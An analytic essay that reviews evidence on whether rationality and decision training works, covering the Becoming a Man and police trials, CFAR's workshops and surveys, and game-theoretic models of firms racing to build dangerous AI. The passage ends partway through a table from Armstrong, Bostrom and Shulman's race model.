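The trials that measured the most serious outcomes took place in Chicago. Becoming a Man, a programme run by the non-profit organisation Youth Guidance, works with young people in neighbourhoods where violence is common. According to Bhatt, Guryan and colleagues (2021), in *Scope Challenges to Social Impact*, the programme is based on the observation that people handle familiar situations automatically because deliberate thought takes effort. This usually works well. A teenager whose safety depends on not looking weak learns to hit back when challenged. The same response to a teacher who tells him to sit down can get him expelled, and if he is carrying a gun it can get somebody killed. The programme teaches participants to notice these reactions and ask whether they suit the situation. Programmes of this kind typically involve 15 to 20 hours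 with a coach.

*Thinking, Fast and Slow?* (Heller, Shah and colleagues, 2017) reported two randomised trials of the programme, in 2009–2010 and 2013–2015, with several thousand young people in total. Taking part reduced total arrests by 28 to 35 percent while the programme ran. Arrests for violent crime fell by 45 to 50 percent, and the high school graduation rate rose by 12 to 19 percent relative to the control group.

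The arrest figures cover the period of the programme, when participants were still seeing a coach. They might have behaved differently because an adult was paying attention to them, or because the next session was a few days away. A third trial, in Chicago's juvenile detention centre, helps with this problem. Researchers tested similar lessons, based on cognitive behavioural therapy, on young people in custody and followed them for 18 months after release. Readmissions fell by about 16 percentage points, or 21 percent. These young people learned the lessons in custody and had to use them after release, which is much closer to the unprompted use that the premise requires.

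It is less certain that better thinking produced these results. In a 2015 working paper, Heller and colleagues looked for but found no positive evidence that the programmes had worked through self-control, social skills or the general benefit of having a mentor. They found some support for the idea that participants had learned to slow down and consider other ways of seeing a situation, but called their data on this question "not ideal".

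People want to expand a successful programme, but Becoming a Man depends heavily on its staff. Bhatt and colleagues use it as an example of how a programme that reaches deeply into each person's life can be hard to extend to many people. Walker and Wilkinson (2019), in *Building the Evidence for Impact and Expansion*, a brief about Youth Guidance's efforts to strengthen Becoming a Man, observe that experiments with programmes for disadvantaged young people often show limited impact and are hard to replicate. Heller (2022), in *When Scale and Replication Work*, gives two general reasons why results change as programmes grow: the treatment changes, and so do the people who receive it. A larger version of Becoming a Man would need many more good coaches. It might also take in young people who were never likely to be arrested, whose arrest rate has little room to fall.

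Anuj Shah, one of the researchers on those trials, later helped test a similar idea on police officers. Dube, MacArthur and Shah argue in *A Cognitive View of Policing* that officers under pressure settle too quickly on one reading of what a person is doing. Their training had officers practise finding other explanations for a person's behaviour. In a randomised trial with 2,070 Chicago police officers, the trained officers used force less often and made fewer discretionary arrests, which are arrests an officer could reasonably have decided not to make. They were also injured less often on duty. They were no less active on patrol, so avoiding work doesn't explain the results. Officers don't report their reasoning each time they stop someone, so records of force and arrests are a better test than any questionnaire.

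### Officials who learn to weigh evidence

Mehmood, Naseer and Chen's *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* reports the trial whose participants were closest to the people who make national policy. Pakistani officials at the rank of deputy minister were randomly assigned to study either a self-help book or causal inference, the methods for working out whether one thing causes another. Afterwards, those who had studied causal inference attached more importance to evidence from experiments, and such evidence had more influence on the policies they chose.

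This matters for the rationality proposal because it shows that officials will sit through such a course and learn from it. But the study measured how officials chose between policies, not whether those policies then did any good. The subject was also fairly narrow. Learning to prefer a randomised trial to a correlation prepares an official well for decisions about school meals or deworming tablets, where such trials exist. Nobody can run a randomised trial of a technology that might cause a catastrophe, so the official would need other skills to make decisions about one.

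| Trial | Comparison group | Effect, and when measured | How general the training was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290 business students in Paris (Sellier and colleagues) | Students who had not played the game; not randomised | 58.8% chose the inferior option against 72.2%; up to 52 days later | Three biases, with no examples from racing |
| 759 firms in Italy and London (Camuffo and colleagues) | Firms taught the same business tools | 9.8 points more likely to stop a project, about €7,000 more revenue; over 9 to 16 months | A general method, practised on the participant's own business |
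| Young people in Becoming a Man (Heller and colleagues) | Randomised control group | Violent-crime arrests down 45–50% during the programme; graduation up 12–19% | A general habit of reflection, practised mostly on conflicts |
| Young people in detention (Bhatt and colleagues) | Randomised control group | Readmissions down 16 points; over 18 months after release | Similar to Becoming a Man |
| 2,070 Chicago police officers (Dube and colleagues) | Randomised control group | Less use of force, fewer discretionary arrests; in the months after training | A general habit of reflection, practised on police encounters |
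| Pakistani officials (Mehmood and colleagues) | Officials who studied a self-help book | Causal evidence had more influence on policy choices | A general method, aimed at policy |

All six studies had a comparison group, unlike the Center for Applied Rationality's before-and-after survey of its workshop participants. As a set, though, they probably make training look more effective than it is, because researchers and journals take more interest in training that works, and these six are not a random sample of all the courses people have tried.

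### General skill or practice for one kind of decision?

People who favour broad training and people who favour training for particular situations can both claim these results.

The similarity of the lessons supports the broad reading. The business students learned to look for evidence against a hypothesis, the entrepreneurs to treat a business plan as a theory that might be false, and the teenagers and police officers to treat their first impression of another person as one possibility among several. These are all versions of "consider the opposite", the strategy that had already worked better than simple warnings in the laboratory. If roughly the same idea improves decisions about engines, start-ups, fights and arrests, the training seems to teach a general skill.

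The entrepreneur trials particularly support this reading because both groups received the same practical instruction, so the gain must have come from the method added for one group. The Innovation Growth Lab describes that method, in an account of the first trial, as a "rational heuristic", a set of routines that can reduce biases in decision-making. Bhatt and colleagues likewise class Becoming a Man as an attempt to change how people make decisions in general, rather than to teach them about one decision, such as whether to binge drink. The programme affected school as well as crime, though a quarrel with a teacher may call for much the same response as one in the street.

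Bhatt and colleagues also explain why general training is attractive in principle. They use the word "scope" for the share of a person's relevant decisions that a measure can affect. Moving fruit to a better place in a school cafeteria costs almost nothing, and in one study it raised the healthy share of the food that children ate there from 33 to 36 percent. If children eat a quarter of their meals at school, their whole diet improves by

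3 × 0.25 = 0.75 percentage points.

The measure is well worth its tiny cost, but it will do very little to reduce obesity. A child who came to think differently about food would also eat differently at home, and general training is meant to have that kind of broader effect.

The first argument for the narrower reading is that each participant practised only one kind of decision. Entrepreneurs worked on their own companies, teenagers on the sort of provocation they meet in their own neighbourhoods, and police officers on encounters with the public. Nobody showed that a trained police officer became better at choosing a mortgage, or that an entrepreneur who tested her business plan also tested her political opinions. The same advice can help in several fields even if training in one doesn't improve performance in another, as when swimming and violin teachers both tell their pupils to slow down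 and attend to technique.

These decisions also recur. A teenager in a violent neighbourhood is challenged often enough for a new response to become a habit, and a police officer stops people on almost every shift. The situation becomes a reminder of the training. This could explain why training worked in these cases when earlier research had found that doctors and other experts reason poorly outside their usual tasks.

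Of the six studies, only the Carter Racing one clearly trained people on one subject and tested their decisions on another. It was also the one without random assignment or real stakes. In the studies with the strongest designs and the most important outcomes, people practised on roughly the decisions they would later face. The evidence therefore favours a view between the two readings, that a general idea about reasoning can improve real decisions when people practise it on similar ones. It might improve all their other decisions too, but nobody has shown that it does. An experimenter could test this fairly cheaply by giving one group of entrepreneurs the same course with examples from medicine and the law, and seeing whether they still applied it to their businesses.

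Until somebody does that, a person who wants better decisions about a dangerous technology has good reason to train people on those decisions specifically. The narrower scope may not matter much. Bhatt and colleagues point out that some outcomes depend on a single choice, such as whether an employee joins a pension scheme, and that a narrowly focused measure can have a large effect on these. Similarly, whether a company releases a dangerous system depends on a few meetings, and it makes little difference whether the people in them also reason well about other things.

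Such training could also help make up for the shortage of feedback on important decisions. Students who work through Carter Racing can learn within the hour whether they chose correctly, because the case is based on a real launch whose outcome is known. Teachers could build a course from dozens of such cases. They would have to include many in which going ahead was the right decision, or students would soon learn to say no without examining the data.

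## What the Center for Applied Rationality tried and what it found

The third premise of the rationality argument is that the people who receive the training make or influence the decisions that matter. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), in the San Francisco Bay Area, acted on that premise. Between 2012 and 2020 it ran about sixty retreats of four days or more, and it came to judge its guests partly by what they might do about AI. In a fundraising post that CFAR published in December 2025, Anna Salamon, who has worked there since 2012 and now runs it, puts total attendance at about 1,900, counting some people more than once.

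### Inside a workshop

A standard workshop lasts four and a half days. About 25 guests share a large house with a dozen staff and volunteers, take classes with many exercises in pairs, and talk over meals and into the evening. They try the techniques on problems from their own lives, such as a project they keep putting off. A workshop cost $3,900 until 2020 and now costs $2,000 to $5,000, depending on income.

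One technique, the trigger-action plan, ties an action to a cue that the person chooses in advance. Someone who regrets hasty emails might decide, "When I reach for the send button, I will read the message through once more." Psychologists call such plans implementation intentions. The experiments on training repeatedly showed that people who knew a rule often failed to notice that it applied. Choosing a cue in advance partly addresses this problem, but the person has to foresee the situation well enough to pick one, which is hard when the danger is unfamiliar.

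In double crux, two people who disagree each look for a crux, a belief that would change their mind about the main question if it turned out to be wrong, and try to find one they share. Suppose two managers at an AI company disagree about publishing the details of a new system. One wants to publish because she thinks rivals will work out the details within months, while the other opposes it because he thinks they would need years. Each would switch sides if the other were right about the timing, so they can stop arguing about openness in general and find out how quickly rivals copied earlier systems. The method depends on both people giving their real reasons. If one of them mainly wants the credit for publishing and doesn't say so, learning about the rivals won't settle the disagreement.

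### From any cause to AI, and back

CFAR began in 2012 without committing to any particular cause. In an impact report, CFAR (2017) described its founding vision as training people in rationality so that some of them would then work more effectively on the world's most important problems. This is close to what Yudkowsky proposed in 2009, and Salamon says she started working on CFAR at his suggestion.

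CFAR's funding was more closely tied to AI risk than its mission was. Salamon writes that a large majority of donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI. They gave because CFAR recruited for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), or because they thought it would otherwise help with AI risk. Many guests came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and had heard that a workshop would make them better at doing good.

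In December 2016 CFAR made AI safety its declared focus. Its staff would now look for people who were likely to affect AI safety and would do it better with more skill in reasoning. In Beckstead's terms, its training became more targeted. A workshop for 25 people can't do much for a whole society, but it might matter if several of them go on to do important research.

Some supporters objected, and a few stopped donating. One argued that if CFAR's staff worked and socialised almost entirely with people who put AI first, they would be tempted to keep only the methods of reasoning that supported that priority. The same critic pointed out that people trying to reduce AI risk have no simple measure of whether they are succeeding, unlike someone working on global warming, who can check the temperature. Defenders of the change replied that people can plan together more easily when they know that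 everyone around them shares an aim.

Salamon's account supports part of the objection. She writes that she judged guests mainly by whether they might do good work on AI safety, give money, or spread the community's culture. She was too tired and frightened about AI to take much interest in guests who could teach her other skills. She says other staff did something similar, and that this made the community of former guests narrower.

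CFAR stopped its regular workshops in 2020, though it ran four free ones in the Czech Republic in 2022. Salamon had changed her mind about how an organisation should use people's time and trust. Staff had worked sixty hours a week or more, and some participants had taken up new mental habits because CFAR told them that doing so would somehow help with AI risk. Neither group could check whether their efforts helped. She now thinks people should make large sacrifices only for things that make sense to them and whose results they can see. Otherwise, she fears, an organisation can do years of hard work that does more harm than good and learn little from it.

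The workshops resumed in November 2025 with part-time instructors. About two-thirds of the programme comes from the old workshops. Salamon says CFAR is no longer working backwards from AI safety, recruiting for it, or asking anyone to attend for its sake. It is also not actively trying to "raise the sanity waterline", the aim Yudkowsky set out in 2009. She wants guests to come if the subject interests them and keep using the techniques if they like the results. If CFAR can't cover its costs on these terms, she plans to close it rather than return to the old ones. The November workshop lost about $28,400, and she expected four workshops in 2026 to lose about $130,600 in total.

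So CFAR no longer makes the sufficiency claim or the marginal claim. This doesn't refute either claim, since Salamon's reasons have more to do with how CFAR treated people and what it could learn than with any measurement of its effect on AI. But supporters can't cite CFAR's present work as an example of their theory in practice.

### One year later

Dan Keys, in *2015 Longitudinal Study*, compared what guests reported about themselves shortly before a workshop and about a year after it. Keys worked for CFAR. His sample was 196 people who attended between February 2014 and April 2015 and answered the first survey, of whom 135, or 69 percent, also answered the second. Their average age was about 27. He gives each result as an effect size:

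*d* = (average score after − average score before) ÷ standard deviation before

An effect size of 0.3 means the average person a year later would rank at about the 62nd percentile of the original group.

| What the survey measured | Effect size | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Using effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Finding that emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
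| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| How often people found a useful new technique | 0.34 | Yes |
| Feeling less "stuck" in life | 0.31 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Confidence in handling problems (self-efficacy) | 0.16 | Yes |
| Emotional stability | 0.13 | Yes |
| A logic puzzle | 0.19 | No |
| Satisfaction with friendships and social life | 0.11 | No |
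| Belief that one can change (growth mindset) | 0.07 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Useful conversations about one's own thinking | 0.02 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

Across the whole study, 13 of 24 measures improved significantly. Chance alone would produce about one such result (24 × 0.05 = 1.2), so guests' answers really had changed, but it is hard to work out why.

Several of the largest changes were on questions that CFAR had written itself and that the workshop had taught participants how to answer well. For example, one question asked how regularly people think in advance about obstacles to a project. Part of the workshop taught participants to do this, and the item rose by 0.48. They may have started planning for obstacles, or they may just have learned that it sounds bad not to. Keys makes this point himself and gives those results less weight.

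He found no clear improvement in reasoning. The survey tested for overconfidence, anchoring and framing effects (changing one's answer when the wording of a choice changes), but guests showed no significant bias on any of the three even before the workshop, so it had no measurable bias to reduce. The fourth test was a puzzle in which Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is not married. Guests had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried person. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Most people answer that they can't tell because they don't know whether Anne is married. The share of correct answers was 34 percent before the workshop and 43 percent after.

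That difference could easily be due to chance. To stop people learning the answers, Keys gave each bias question to half of the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards, which left only about 60 people in each group. He says the study was too small to measure biases in this group of people and did not focus on how well they formed accurate beliefs. The study therefore can't settle whether CFAR made anyone more epistemically rational. It offers better, though still weak, evidence about instrumental rationality, since people said they worked with more motivation and finished more of what they started.

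The lack of a control group makes even those gains hard to interpret. For instance, satisfaction with romantic life rose by 0.15, apparently because more participants had a partner (67 percent, up from 58). People who already had partners were no happier with them. Many single people in their twenties find a partner within a year anyway, so the workshop may not have caused the increase.

Keys argues that most of the traits that rose don't normally rise at that age, and that conscientiousness grows by only about 0.03 a year. He also found that people who answered the second survey after fifteen months had gained no more than those who answered after six, which counts against steady improvement from other causes. This finding doesn't rule out a one-off recovery, because someone who signs up when life feels stuck will often feel less stuck six months later anyway, and nobody answered the second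 survey sooner than that. Keys asked five colleagues whether guests tended to arrive at a high or a low point. Their average answer was 0.4 on a scale from −10 to 10, and all five stressed that they were guessing.

The people who dropped out are a smaller worry. If none of them had changed at all, the largest effect in the table would shrink to

0.45 × 0.69 ≈ 0.31,

which would still be a worthwhile gain. When Keys pressed the guests of two workshops until 88 percent of them had replied, the average gain was no smaller than in the full sample.

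### The trial with a control group

CFAR had run a better-designed study earlier. In 2012 it randomly admitted some workshop applicants so it could compare them with the others a year later, and it also asked their friends to rate them. In a footnote to the 2015 study, Keys says the trial found significant increases in self-efficacy and emotional stability. He warns that the small sample and long list of outcomes make false positives more likely and tend to exaggerate any effect that reaches significance. Both traits rose again in the 2015 study, but only slightly.

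A member of the 2012 control group later complained publicly that CFAR had never reported the trial's results. Keys agreed that this had been a mistake, said the staff had thought the trial too small to be informative, and promised to write it up. Neither the 2015 study nor the 2017 report contains the full results.

Even a small trial with unclear results would have been worth publishing, because random admission controls for ordinary change over time and recovery from a low point, which the 2015 survey could not do. The friends' answers would have been useful too, since a friend has less reason than the participant to say an expensive workshop worked. Keys reported in 2015 that he had nearly finished collecting a second set of friends' ratings, but the 2017 report leaves those out as well.

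### What former guests went on to do

By 2017 CFAR was more interested in its alumni's effect on the world, and especially on AI risk, than in their conscientiousness. It surveyed alumni in 2016 and 2017, and staff read the answers to decide who had an "increase in expected impact". To count, a person had to be on a high-impact path substantially better than their old one, and CFAR had to have played a significant part in the change.

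Of 894 alumni, 159 qualified, or about 18 percent. They included 15 people who had worked at or with MIRI, 19 at other organisations concerned with AI or effective altruism, and 28 who had taken concrete steps towards technical work on AI safety but had no job in it yet. Another 32 qualified mainly by giving at least $5,000 or planning to give at least 5 percent of their income. Thirteen had worked for CFAR itself or for related summer camps, and counting that work as an impact of CFAR's training is somewhat circular.

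The true number could be higher, because about half of the alumni didn't answer the survey and CFAR left out many who gave too little detail. It could also be lower, because CFAR ran the workshops and also decided what counted as high impact and how much credit it deserved, often based on what people were expected to do later.

CFAR then asked 29 of its highest-impact alumni for interviews and completed profiles of 22. It dropped five because CFAR seemed to have made little difference to their paths. The interviewers asked people what they would have been doing if they had never come across CFAR, which is a better question than whether the workshop helped. Staff concluded that 13 of the 22 had gained at least as much in expected impact as an effective altruist organisation gains from a new employee. The 22 worked at places such as MIRI, Google DeepMind's safety team and Open Philanthropy,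 a large grant-maker, so CFAR reached people with some influence over AI safety research and its funding.

CFAR (2017) had published a few such stories in *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk*. The impact report retells the story of Benya Fallenstein, who became one of MIRI's lead researchers. She had worked with MIRI while studying in Vienna, and MIRI had discussed hiring her, but she found the idea of leaving her doctorate unbearable and couldn't explain why. Shortly after a workshop in July 2013, a CFAR staff member talked it through with her using goal factoring, which involves listing the aims an action serves and looking for other ways to meet each one. She found that the drawbacks of leaving were fixable, and made plans to join MIRI.

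### Skill, recruitment, friendship or selection

A rationality technique may have helped Fallenstein make a better decision, but she was also talking to someone from an organisation close to MIRI, and she was already doing MIRI's kind of research before she came. The careers of the other alumni could likewise reflect better reasoning, recruitment into AI safety, new friends in the field, or CFAR's choice of people who were already heading into the field.

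Selection clearly explains a lot. All 12 of the profiled alumni who worked directly on AI safety had heard of the subject before they came to CFAR, and it was already a major focus for eight of them. Staff had recognised most of the 22 as especially promising when they arrived. In the wider survey, 32 percent of people with earlier ties to effective altruism or the rationality community had an increase in expected impact, compared with 14 percent of the rest. Training may work better on people who already care about these problems, which would explain some of the gap, but the gap would also appear if those people would have increased their impact without CFAR.

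Recruitment probably played a part too. By CFAR's own rating, workshops focused on AI had about 3.3 times as much impact per participant as ordinary ones. For four of the nine people doing technical safety work, the most influential part of their contact with CFAR was an AI programme, although only about a ninth of its programmes were of that kind. However, these workshops also attracted different people, so the figures can't separate recruitment from selection.

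The evidence on whether workshops led to friendships is mixed. Salamon says many participants told her they had made friends at a workshop for the first time since finishing college a decade or more earlier, which she sees as part of the purpose rather than a side effect. Some alumni found jobs through people they met there. Among survey respondents with an increase in impact, 29 percent had moved to the Bay Area because of CFAR, compared with 7 percent of other respondents. Yet Keys found no significant change in participants' satisfaction with their social lives or in the number of people they could confide in. Salamon and Keys may both be right, since one well-placed friend can change someone's career without much changing the average size of participants' social circles.

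Several alumni did credit skills, saying they had learned to consider unusual options, to think about catastrophe without feeling overwhelmed, or to use a particular technique at work. CFAR admits that it finds career changes much easier to assess than improvements in thinking. In September 2016 it ran a workshop meant to help machine learning researchers think more carefully about the effects of AI. A year later, it still found it hard to say how well the workshop had worked.

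Better data could separate these explanations. If CFAR had 200 suitable applicants and admitted half of them by lottery, comparing how many in each half were working on AI safety five years later would show how much selection explains. To isolate the effect of skill, CFAR could send another group to an equally long retreat with the same kind of company and the same talk about AI, but no lessons in reasoning. If that group's careers changed as much as those of the workshop group, the lessons didn't cause the change. Skill should also show up in people who never change jobs, so experts who don't know who attended could rate these people's decisions or research from before and after the workshop.

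On the existing evidence, CFAR probably sped up or secured the careers of some people who were already leaning towards AI safety. That supports a narrow version of the third premise, in which trainers pick people likely to have an impact and help them into positions where they have one. It provides very little evidence about whether those people then made better decisions because they reasoned better.

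CFAR's report acknowledges that its method would also tend to miss people whom CFAR influenced for the worse. In a comment on the post announcing CFAR's return, one former guest wrote that a workshop ten years earlier had finally got them to study how to contribute to AI capabilities. They now thought this had been bad, and suspected that most ways of making people more effective end up helping the least cautious AI researchers. This is one person's account, but it shows how someone can get better at pursuing a goal without getting better at judging which goal to pursue.

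### The critics and their answers

The harshest public critic is Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR from 2015 to 2019, directed its curriculum for much of that time and wrote its handbook. He said he would strongly discourage friends and relatives from attending the new workshops. He considers guests vulnerable because they spend days in an isolated house, examining their goals and habits of mind with instructors who have higher status than they do. He alleged that some staff had their own agendas, often undisclosed, that could come before a guest's interests. He thought more than 95 percent of guests had been fine, but he didn't trust some members of the current team with the rest. He declined to give details, saying he was being as specific as he could.

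Salamon rejects the charge. She says she felt a duty of care towards guests and generally told them when she hoped to recruit them for AI safety. She does admit that CFAR made a mistake by encouraging people to adopt a group's way of seeing things, which can damage their judgement even when everyone is honest and kind. Another person who had worked with her defended AIRCS, a series of workshops that recruited openly for MIRI. Staff could spend days in deep personal conversation with someone, then quickly decide in a meeting that the person wasn't good enough. This sometimes felt callous, but the defender knew of no participant whom staff had exploited or treated badly.

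Outsiders can't settle this dispute without the details, but Sabien's long experience at CFAR is a reason to take him seriously. His estimate is also compatible with the good average results in Keys's survey. If a workshop helped 95 of every 100 guests a little and harmed the other five, the average could still rise, particularly if those who were harmed were less likely to answer a survey from CFAR.

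Salamon knows of two full manic or psychotic episodes during or soon after a workshop, among about 1,800 people. One seemed to follow the use of cannabis supplied by another guest. She also knows of one episode in someone who had accepted a place but not yet attended. These numbers are too small to show whether the workshops raise the risk, and they include only the cases she heard about. CFAR now advises people with a history of mania or psychosis to stay away, or at least to ask their psychiatrist first. One commenter found it alarming that the question arises at all, because they thought training in telling what is real should help people prone to losing track of it.

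Others doubted that the techniques were special. A guest at one of the 2022 workshops enjoyed it but thought the material resembled a time-management course combined with group coaching. Salamon calls the curriculum "fairly cool" but says it "didn't feedback its way to superpowers". She had hoped each round of teaching would make CFAR better at teaching, until its graduates could do things that other people couldn't.

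Her most damaging admission is about how CFAR itself reasoned. She used to claim that CFAR was doing things in the best or most rational way, so when someone publicly proposed a better plan, she felt she had to adopt it or refute it. She sometimes withheld information about how CFAR worked so that people could not criticise its plans. She feared that even a few vocal critics would destroy the staff's morale. CFAR's leaders knew more about bias than almost any of their guests, but they still had a strong incentive to avoid hearing that they were wrong.

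## Do better-reasoning individuals make better collective choices?

Groups make many of the important decisions about dangerous technology, so the rationality argument depends on its fourth premise, that better reasoning by individuals produces better collective choices. This premise needs testing because a group can combine its members' judgements badly, and people who all see a danger may still have good reasons to press ahead. Group members may also want different things, in which case better reasoning could just make them more effective opponents.

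### Nine people and a vote

In the Carter Racing study in Paris, 72.2 percent of the untrained business students and 58.8 percent of the trained ones made the wrong choice, which was to race. Suppose that nine such students form a team, judge the case independently and go with the majority. The team chooses wrongly if at least five members do. If each member is wrong with probability *p*, the chance of exactly *k* wrong votes is

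C(9, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(9 − *k*)

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of nine. For five untrained students, this is 126 × 0.722⁵ × 0.278⁴, or about 14.8 percent. Adding up the chances for five to nine wrong votes gives the team's error rate.

| Wrong votes | Untrained team | Trained team |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.8% | 25.5% |
| 6 | 25.6% | 24.3% |
| 7 | 28.5% | 14.9% |
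| 8 | 18.5% | 5.3% |
| 9 | 5.3% | 0.8% |
| Team chooses wrongly | about 93% | about 71% |

Training lowers the team's error rate by about 22 percentage points, compared with 13 for an individual, so voting magnifies the benefit. But both teams do worse than their average member. The Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 theorem explains why. As *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes it, if members judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and eventually almost infallible. If each is more likely to be wrong, the majority becomes less reliable as the group grows. A team of 101 trained students would choose to race about 96 percent of the time. If training had instead cut the individual error rate to 45 percent, a team of nine would be wrong only 38 percent of the time.

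Real teams usually talk before they decide. If anyone who compares the two charts correctly can always convince the others, the team fails only when all nine members misread them. That happens about 5 percent of the time without training and less than 1 percent with it. Yudkowsky's hope that colleagues would correct one another rests on this optimistic picture. If everyone copies the boss instead, the team's error rate is the boss's own, which is 72 percent without training and 59 percent with it. The same nine trained people could therefore be wrong about 1 percent of the time if the correct member always persuades the rest, 59 percent if they copy the boss, or 71 percent if they decide by majority vote.

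Secret voting stops people from copying one another, but it doesn't make their errors independent. *Jury Theorems* points out that voters usually share evidence, concepts and methods, so whatever misleads one of them tends to mislead the rest. Suppose nine managers are each wrong 30 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, their majority would be wrong about 10 percent of the time. But suppose they all read the same reports, a quarter of which are misleading, and each manager is wrong about 10 percent of the clear ones and 90 percent of the misleading ones. Each manager is still wrong 30 percent of the time overall, but the majority is now wrong about 25 percent of the time, because it is wrong about nearly every misleading report. Adding more managers who read the same reports would not bring that figure below 25 percent.

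Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, proved that enlarging a jury can be harmful, up to a certain size, when its members' votes are positively correlated. Shared incentives also produce correlated errors. If all nine managers own shares that will rise when a product launches, they will all tend to read a doubtful safety report optimistically.

Training could help a great deal here if it taught people to ask what a report leaves out. The first Carter Racing chart, for example, leaves out the races in which the engine survived. If training cut each manager's error rate on misleading reports from 90 to 40 percent, the majority's overall error rate would fall from 25 to about 7 percent. Better individual reasoning can therefore still improve group decisions when members share evidence, but only if the training addresses the mistakes they make together.

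### When racing is the rational choice

Condorcet's theorem assumes that there is a correct answer and that the group will act on it. Rival companies may not make decisions as a group. Suppose two companies are developing the same dangerous technology, and each can either hold back until safety methods improve or race ahead. The first number in each cell is company A's payoff and the second is company B's.

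| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence as a game of this kind, then argues that supporters of racing overestimate what they would gain from it.

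Better reasoning can't help the companies if these payoffs are right, because each is already making its best choice. It can help if they have underestimated the danger. Suppose both realize that racing alone would have a payoff of only 3, because the winner might lose control of what it builds, and that joint restraint would have a payoff of 4.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
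| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Joint restraint is now stable, since a company that breaks it drops from 4 to 3. But joint racing is stable too. If B is racing, A gets 2 by racing and only 1 by holding back. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and each company's choice depends on what it expects of the other. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is better for A when

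4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) > 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*),

which simplifies to *q* > ½. A company that fully understands the danger should still race if it thinks its rival probably will.

Training only one side may therefore achieve nothing. If A has learned of the danger but B still sees the payoffs in the first table, B will race whatever A does, and A, knowing this, will race too. Even if both have learned of the danger, each must also believe that the other has. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that rational, well-informed states racing towards superintelligence would face this sort of "trust dilemma", and that mutual restraint is both preferable and achievable. The second table supports the claim that restraint is preferable, but whether it is achievable depends on whether each state can get enough assurance about the other, for example through a verified agreement.

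### How dangerous, and how well each side can see

A one-off choice between two options leaves out a good deal, because companies can watch each other and change speed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that do this. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability grows. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, where 1 is a firm's top speed. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. The danger of racing can be summed up in one number, the effective hazard λ. The outcome depends on where λ falls:

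- if λ < (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not;
- if λ lies between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both are equilibria;
- if λ > (1 − *g*)α, restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with λ = 0.9, where both firms would be better off if neither went faster than safety research. But if the leader slows down while its rival keeps racing, it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. Even this loss of about 1.5 percent is enough to keep the race going.

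The firms in this model know how large the risk is. Real firms might underestimate it, in which case better reasoning could move them from the first range into the second, where restraint becomes possible, or into the third, where racing stops being an equilibrium. That last case is the best one for the rationality proposal, but it requires the technology to be very dangerous and the firms to find out early enough. If safety research is already far behind, the leading firm in the model keeps racing even in the third range, because it would lose too much by waiting for the research to catch up.

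An earlier paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), examines how much the firms need to trust each other's rationality. In its model, a firm that stops can't restart, and each firm suspects that its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. The paper focuses on the case where a rational firm wants to stop if its rival does, as some company leaders said of themselves in 2026. With little trust, two rational firms race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to the end. With high trust, they are very unlikely to race forever. Two rational firms can therefore still race to disaster if they lack good evidence of each other's rationality.

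*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played such a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The researchers expected fewer unsafe choices at 90 percent than at 60 but found no difference. Players' general attitude to risk also didn't predict their choices.

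Players did respond to their rivals. The odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high when the rival had just made one. Being behind also seemed to encourage unsafe choices, but this result was less robust, and the researchers had planned neither analysis in advance. The setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when they might harm everyone. It does give some reason to doubt that a more accurate estimate of the danger will by itself slow a race.

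### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is even less encouraging about what well-informed people will do. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

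Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity". A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues work out the risk when teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everybody's. With nothing known, for instance, the chance of disaster among *n* teams is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. Their formulas give these results for two teams and μ = 1.5:

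| What teams know about capabilities | Chance of disaster, *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 0% |
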